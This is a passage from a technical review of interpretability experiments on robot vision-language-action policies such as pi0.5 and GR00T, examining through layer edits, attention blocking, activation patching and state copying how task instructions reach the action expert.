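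The gain from separate scaling is solid. Some of the development tasks came from the same suite, but the reach rate still rose from 18.2% to 42.5% on episodes that shared neither a task nor a starting state with those tasks. In the 500 paired Object episodes, separate scaling gained 153 reaches and lost none.

The levelling-off probably occurs because the guidance helps with some objects but not others. It raised the count for the milk from 0 to 46 of 50 episodes but added nothing for the barbecue sauce. The sauce's name does not direct pi0.5's attention to the sauce, and v_g has no reliable direction for it, so increasing the multiple cannot help. On pi0, whose name attention does not follow moved objects, the same guidance produced 6 reaches in 500 episodes and no successes.

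The ordinary policy reached 24% of Goal objects that had been moved by more than 30 centimetres, and the guided policy reached 50%. When the researchers replaced v_g with a push towards the object's true position, the arm reached 81% of the objects, but success rose only to 18%. Most of the remaining failures in those scenes happened after the arm had reached the object.

The mid-episode switches show the same limit in time rather than space. Li and colleagues measured how much of the required change in movement pi0.5 makes when the instruction changes, using a ratio much like the progress score s defined earlier. In one episode where the arm was already at the first bowl, the action tokens' attention to the instruction was still at 92% of its initial level, but the movement changed by only 0.13 of the required amount. Their explanation is that in the demonstrations, the images and the arm's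 motion reveal the task once the arm is on its way. From then on, ignoring the instruction gives the same training loss as following it, so training need not preserve the instruction's effect.

Scaling the instruction's effect does little if that effect has nearly vanished. When the instruction switched late between two identical bowls, unmodified pi0.5 followed the new instruction in 1.2% of trials. The best inference-time remedy that targeted the instruction without moving the arm reached 11.2%. Moving the arm to a state from which the new task normally proceeds, then letting the unmodified policy continue, reached 93.1%.

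## Which layers carry the instruction into the action

Editing a single layer in the backbone shows how late the states at the instruction positions still determine the task, while editing one in the action expert shows whether the instruction changes the computation of the movement at that layer. The layers identified by these edits can differ even in pi0 and pi0.5, where each layer of the action expert attends to the backbone layer at the same depth, because the instruction's content may leave its own positions early and still affect later layers of the action expert through the image tokens.

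### Edits to the backbone work best in early layers

Grant and colleagues tried several of the backbone's 18 layers (numbered 0 to 17) when they restored pi0.5's missing goal under a filler prompt. Adding their single direction at the instruction positions gave 113 successes in 150 episodes at layer 2 and 74 at layer 5. In a pilot, they found no effect at layers 9 and 13.

The edit changes a layer's output, so the stored instruction states change from the next layer on, and the image states change from one layer after that. The table gives the number of layers at which the action expert can still attend to changed states.

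| Edited layer | Successes | Layers with changed instruction states | Layers with changed image states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 113/150 | 15 | 14 |
| 5 | 74/150 | 12 | 11 |
| 9 | No effect in pilot | 8 | 7 |
| 13 | No effect in pilot | 4 | 3 |

The late edits may have failed because too few layers remained, or because image tokens normally take up the goal earlier. Suppose the image tokens attend to the instruction mainly in layers 3 to 8. A patch at layer 9 then puts the right content at positions the image tokens no longer draw on, while the image tokens keep what they took from the filler. If the action expert relies on the image tokens, the expert still doesn't receive the goal, even though the patched states encode it perfectly. So a failed late edit doesn't show that the instruction has stopped mattering by that layer, because its content may have moved to the image tokens.

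This explanation fits Shi and colleagues' finding that pi0.5 does the right Goal task when all text is hidden from its action tokens. It also fits the results of Swann and colleagues, who redirected the planned movement by copying image states.

In a comparable experiment on GR00T N1.5, Grant and colleagues restored the task in 94 of 100 episodes with an edit at backbone layer 2 and in 93 with one at layer 6, so the later edit worked about as well. If the images come first in GR00T's prompt, the image tokens cannot take up the instruction until after the backbone. The edit also includes any tokens after the instruction, so it would then cover every position that could carry the instruction through the backbone. The comparison is not exact, since the GR00T edit used a separate vector for each position, but it suggests that the edit should keep working up to the last backbone layer that GR00T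 uses, which would be easy to check.

Another experiment by Grant and colleagues suggests that a lack of remaining layers does not fully explain why an instruction edit at layer 13 had no effect. They replaced the states at all of pi0.5's backbone positions, including the image positions, with a reconstruction of their average, so that every position held the same vector. On the Object suite, this reduced success to 0% at layers 0 to 12 and to 5% at layer 13. At layers 14 to 17, success was between 60% and 85%, compared with 87.5% without the edit. After the edit at layer 13, only four layers of the action expert attend to the averaged states, yet the robot almost always failed. The action expert therefore still responds strongly to the backbone at that depth. Each layer had only 20 episodes, but the jump in success between layers 13 and 14 is too large to be chance.

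Grant and colleagues attribute the success at layers 14–17 to how little late backbone states vary between positions. The architecture may explain much of it, because averaging at layer 17 cannot affect the actions and averaging at layer 14 affects only three layers of the action expert.

The layer where information is easiest to find can also differ from the layer where an edit works. When Grant and colleagues trained classifiers to identify the goal from pi0.5's backbone states, accuracy rose from 56.4% at layer 0 to 76.4% at layer 13, then fell to 68.9% at layer 17. The edit had failed at layer 13, where the classifier was most accurate. If each classifier used the same 114 samples as the study's main goal classifier, these percentages have a margin of error of about eight or nine points. The rise from layer 0 is probably real, but the exact peak is uncertain.

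### Single-layer blending in pi0

Li found that early layers had more effect than later ones in pi0 as well. Applying text latent interpolation to all layers raised success on the recombined tasks from 9% to 83%. When Li edited one layer at a time, several of the earliest layers each gave more than 20% success. Success began to fall after layer 6 and recovered to 10% at layer 16.

Li concludes that each layer can work independently and contributes to the result, but only the results for the early layers support this. Editing layer 16 gave 10% success, about the same as the 9% without an edit, so the "recovery" there may only mean that the edit had stopped doing harm. Success was even lower in the late layers before it, which suggests that edits there disturbed pi0 without redirecting it.

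The gap between 20% and 83% doesn't necessarily mean that pi0 spreads the instruction over many layers. Editing every layer also makes the total edit much stronger, because the additions accumulate, so a larger edit at one early layer might close part of the gap. Li's tasks are also harder to restore than those of Grant and colleagues, because the robot has to complete two movements in sequence and the edit has to change at the right time.

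### Blocking attention one layer at a time

Shi and colleagues tested which layers pi0.5 needs by blocking attention at a single layer. The residual stream can carry information past one blocked layer, so they also blocked windows of three, five and seven neighbouring layers. If blocking all layers is destructive but blocking any one window is harmless, they conclude that the dependence is distributed. If blocking one narrow window causes a large drop, they treat that window as a possible bottleneck.

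On LIBERO-10, blocking attention from action tokens to text left success near the baseline at every depth, but blocking attention to images reduced it to 4% at the most sensitive depth. The curves for the other suites use seven-layer windows, so the 4% may also come from blocking a group of layers rather than one. Either way, pi0.5 depends on the images much more at some depths than at others, which matches the sharp change in the averaging experiment.

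The action expert may still use the instruction, even though success stayed flat when text was blocked at individual layers. The action tokens may be able to attend to the same words at other layers, and they can also receive the instruction through image tokens, which were not blocked. When the researchers blocked text at every layer, most of the drop in success on LIBERO-10 came from hiding the start and newline tokens. The layer-by-layer curves therefore rule out a single essential depth for reading text, but provide little evidence of how much the instruction contributes. In OpenVLA, by contrast, success fell to 0% when they blocked text at any of several depths.

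### Changing the instruction and patching the action expert

Wulff and Cangelosi looked for the instruction's effect inside the action expert. They took 10,000 time steps at random from LIBERO-10 demonstrations and changed each instruction in up to five ways:

- replacing a noun or verb with a synonym
- replacing it with a more general word, such as "fruit" for "apple"
- reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right"
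- replacing nouns with objects that appear in no LIBERO scene
- deleting the whole instruction

For each change, they ran pi0.5 or GR00T N1.7 with the original instruction (the clean run) and the changed one (the corrupted run). They then repeated the corrupted run with the clean state at one layer of the action expert. The patch came directly after the attention block, before the feed-forward part of the layer, because attention is where the backbone's information enters. With M as the flow-matching loss against the original demonstration, the effect of patching layer ℓ is

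M(corrupted run with clean state at ℓ) − M(corrupted run)

A negative number means that the clean state brought the predicted velocity closer to the demonstration.

The main results come from a faster approximation of this patch, and they differ between the two models.

| | pi0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers with the largest effects | The earliest layers, around layer 6, and after layer 12 | Layers 0 to 10, fading in the second half |
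| Layers that respond most to reversed directions | 1 | 3, 5 and 7 |
| Nouns and verbs | Slightly more sensitive to verbs | More sensitive to nouns |
| Objects absent from the scene | Smaller effect than changing a verb | About the same effect as a synonym |

In both models, reversing a direction had the largest effects in early layers. In the late layers of GR00T, deleting the instruction had the strongest effect.

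Wulff and Cangelosi connect GR00T's pattern to the layers where its action tokens attend to text, which are only every fourth layer (0, 4, 8 and so on). The effect spikes at layer 5, just after one of these layers. The similarity between clean and corrupted states also changes in a four-layer cycle. The researchers treat the link as a hypothesis because pi0.5 and GR00T differ in more than how they attend to text.

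The effects are higher at every odd layer, including layers 3 and 7, which follow layers that attend only to images, so the schedule doesn't explain the whole pattern. The odd layers are self-attention layers, where the action tokens exchange information they already have. The instruction could have entered at layers 0 and 4 and become more influential as the action tokens combined it. Alternatively, it could have entered through image tokens at layers 2 and 6. An experimenter could separate these explanations by blocking text at one of the eight text-reading layers at a time and seeing which peaks disappear.

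Layer 0 is especially informative for pi0.5 because a change in wording can reach the action tokens there only by the direct route. Wulff and Cangelosi found that actually patching layers 0 and 1 had clear effects, often larger than the approximation had predicted. This is evidence that the direct route influences the predicted velocity, even though pi0.5 can usually do the task without it. Changing the instruction can also change its length, which shifts the action tokens' positions, but the earlier test with one extra token suggests that small shifts have little effect.

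### Estimating patches from gradients

Patching every layer is expensive, because each layer requires another run of the model. The faster approximation is attribution patching, which estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. The backward pass gives the gradient of M at each layer, which describes how M would respond to a very small change in the state there. The estimate multiplies this gradient by the full difference between the clean and corrupted states:

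(a_clean − a_corrupted)ᵀ ∇M(a_corrupted)

This assumes that M changes at a constant rate from one state to the other, which is often false for attention. In the earlier blending example, an instruction token's score rose from 4 below the image token's to 4 above it, and its attention weight rose from 0.02 to 0.98. The slope at the starting point is about 0.018 per unit of score, so over the full change of 8 it predicts an increase of 0.14 instead of the true 0.96.

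Wulff and Cangelosi made the actual patches at selected layers to check the estimates. In the table, Pearson correlation measures how closely the estimated and actual effects follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation compares only their rankings.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.7 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| pi0.5 | 0.089 | 0.097 |
| pi0.5 without reversed directions | 0.097 | 0.251 |

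Attribution patching estimates are a good substitute for actual patching in GR00T but almost useless in pi0.5. The most serious errors were in the direction of the effect. At layers 2, 3, 5 and 14 of pi0.5, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, but the actual patches had effects of about −0.05 to −0.35. Some of the layer pattern reported for pi0.5 may therefore come from the approximation. The strong effects in early layers are the most reliable part of the pattern, because they also appeared in the actual patches.

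Wulff and Cangelosi base their suggestion that later layers compensate for the changed instruction on negative effects in some late layers, which are weak evidence for it. Under their formula, a negative effect means that restoring the original instruction reduced the loss, as one would normally expect, while compensation would produce a positive effect.

### What the flow-matching loss can show

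The loss always compares the prediction with the original demonstration, even when the instruction has changed. For example, one LIBERO-10 instruction is to put the white mug on the left plate and the yellow and white mug on the right plate. If left and right are swapped, a policy that follows the new instruction perfectly moves away from the demonstration and gets a higher loss, but a confused policy can get a higher loss too. The score therefore shows that the instruction influenced the action but doesn't show that the policy understood it, as Wulff and Cangelosi also point out.

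Reversing a direction gives the policy another possible movement because the other plate is in the scene, but naming an absent object gives it no new destination, and repeating the original movement may be the most reasonable response. The small effect of absent objects is therefore not good evidence that a policy ignores nouns. Only some of the LIBERO-10 instructions contain a direction, so the results for reversed directions also come from fewer tasks.

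The test could understate the instruction's importance for two reasons. First, the samples come from whole demonstrations, including steps where the arm's position already reveals the task. Second, if the experiment draws τ evenly from 0 to 1, as the paper's training formula does, many of the noisy chunks already resemble the right movement. Separate results for τ near 0 would show the instruction's effect when the noisy action gives little information about that movement.

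Wulff and Cangelosi also compared the clean and corrupted states with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same samples are close together or far apart in both sets of states. Reversing the directions in the instructions barely changed CKA in GR00T, although it had a large effect on the loss. The researchers suggest that words such as "left" and "right" have similar representations, so a small change in the state can have a large effect on the action.

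Another possible explanation is that CKA can miss a change in the state. Suppose one component of the state is 1 for "left" and −1 for "right". Reversing every instruction flips the component's sign in every sample. The "left" samples are still close to each other and far from the "right" samples, so CKA doesn't change, even though the component now indicates the opposite direction. Directly measuring the distance between each clean state and its corrupted version would distinguish a small change from this kind of reversal.

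### Copying another task's action states

After the action expert reads the instruction, its states also have to represent a movement. Grant and colleagues tested what the last two layers (16 and 17) contain by copying their states between tasks. They recorded the residual stream at all 50 action positions in these layers during a successful donor episode. They then used the recording to overwrite the same states at every time step of a recipient episode with a different scene and instruction.

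In pi0.5, the robot's actions were closer to the donor task's than to the recipient's in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed the recipient's task in 2.6%. With random vectors of the same length, the actions were closer to the donor's in 45.5% of 200 episodes, about what chance would give.

The 99.6% is an override rate. Each comparison starts from the difference between two cosine similarities:

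Δ = cos(patched action, donor action) − cos(patched action, recipient action)

A positive Δ means that the patched action points more in the donor's direction. Grant and colleagues treat values between −0.05 and 0.05 as ties and exclude them, so

override rate = P(Δ > 0.05, given that |Δ| > 0.05)

They also report a version that keeps the ties and counts every positive Δ as an override. For some policies, the result depends heavily on this choice and on whether Δ compares the commanded actions or the gripper's velocity.

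| Policy | Actions, ties excluded | Actions, ties included | Gripper velocity, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|
| pi0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | – |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 39.5% | 52.8% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | – | 6.7% |

X-VLA looks as easy to override as pi0.5 only when ties, which make up 60% of its steps, are excluded. Ties cannot explain the gap for GR00T, because they make up only 5.6% of the velocity comparisons. The velocity figure covers 180 episodes instead of 270, but the larger difference is probably in what the two measures include. An action also contains rotation and gripper commands, and the gripper command can dominate the cosine if the arm moves only a little at each step.

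GR00T's arm movement was usually closer to the recipient's task than to the donor's by the velocity measure, but the arm never completed the recipient's task. The edit seems to have disrupted the movement more than replaced it. The action-based rate also varied between suites, from 85.6% on Goal to 33.3% on the long tasks.

Even in pi0.5, a high override rate doesn't mean the arm followed the donor's path. In one test of 54 episodes, shuffling the recorded steps reduced the override rate only from 100% to 87%. In three other versions of pi0.5, it stayed between 70% and 83% after shuffling. An arm that receives the steps in random order can't reproduce the original movement, so the rate must partly reflect a general similarity in direction.

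Grant and colleagues checked the arm's path with dynamic time warping, which compares the shapes of two trajectories while allowing for differences in speed. The path was closer to the donor's in 90.7% of 270 Goal episodes and 86.4% of 44 Spatial episodes. On the long tasks, it was closer in only 45.8% of 24 episodes, perhaps because the edited runs often ended early. The shape comparison is better evidence than the 99.6% figure that pi0.5 follows the donor's movement, but it shows a less complete effect.

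### The same test on a robot arm

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a UR10e, an industrial robot arm, after training pi0.5 on seven tabletop tasks. Without edits, the policy completed 160 of 210 trials. They copied states between two tasks, stacking one block on another and putting a soft toy in a bowl. They also reused the donor's starting noise. The table shows how often the robot did the donor's task instead of the instructed one.

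| Edit | Block states, toy instruction | Toy states, block instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Donor's action states | 26/26 | 18/26 |
| None | 0/24 | 0/25 |
| Random vectors of equal length | 0/25 | 1/23 |

In the eight trials that count against the toy states, the arm also began by reaching for the toy, but failed to grasp it and then did something else.

The researchers then moved the donor task's object 10 to 15 centimetres from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper there, often on empty air. When they swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. When pi0.5 received the donor task's instruction without copied states, it reached for the moved object. The policy can therefore find the object from the live images, and the copied states cause the arm to return to the old position.

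### Why late action states contain a movement plan

Most of this result follows from the location of the edit. After layer 17, pi0.5 only normalises the action tokens' states and converts them into velocities, so overwriting all 50 states imposes the donor's velocities, whatever the cameras show. With the donor's starting noise, the arm replays a recorded movement and would miss an object that had been moved. Overwriting layer 16 as well has no further effect, because the edit at layer 17 replaces everything that layer 16 could have changed.

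Grant and colleagues describe the copied content as a motor program tied to absolute positions in the workspace. The robot-arm test shows that the copied states specify a movement that doesn't adjust to the object's new position. The unedited policy did adjust when the object was moved, so the test doesn't show that pi0.5 normally stores tasks as fixed positions. In LIBERO, where the actions are displacements, replaying them from the same starting posture would also lead the arm to the same place. Starting the arm elsewhere would test whether the copied movement leads to a fixed position or only repeats the displacements.

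The late states may still contain the instruction alongside the movement. Grant and colleagues' classifier told four Goal tasks apart with 71.9% accuracy using pi0.5's action states at layer 17. But different tasks require different movements, so the classifier may have relied on the planned motion rather than a separate representation of the words.

To test whether the task information has its own effect, they copied only the 20 of 1,024 components that best distinguished the tasks. The recipient's task still succeeded in every episode for three of five pairs, while copying all the components usually caused complete failure. They see this as evidence that the goal and the movement occupy separate parts of the state. But copying only the 15 components most closely linked to the arm's motion had just as little effect, so both edits may have been too small to change the action.

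Averaging the states over the 50 action positions gives clearer evidence of a detailed plan. When Grant and colleagues replaced each action token's state with a reconstruction of that average, success on the Object suite fell from 93.8% to 8.9% on average across the action expert's layers. Success was 83.6% when they reconstructed each position separately. A detailed plan would explain this gap because movements have to differ from one action to the next, while a goal such as "pick up the milk" could be the same at every position. Part of the drop may come from losing each position's own noise, which the network needs for denoising.

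Copying states at earlier layers of the action expert would reveal more about the instruction, because the later layers could still attend to the live images and adjust the movement. The experimenter could copy states from another instruction in the same scene, then move the object that instruction requested. If the robot went to the object's new position, that would suggest the copied states identified the object, whereas going to the old position would suggest they already specified a destination.
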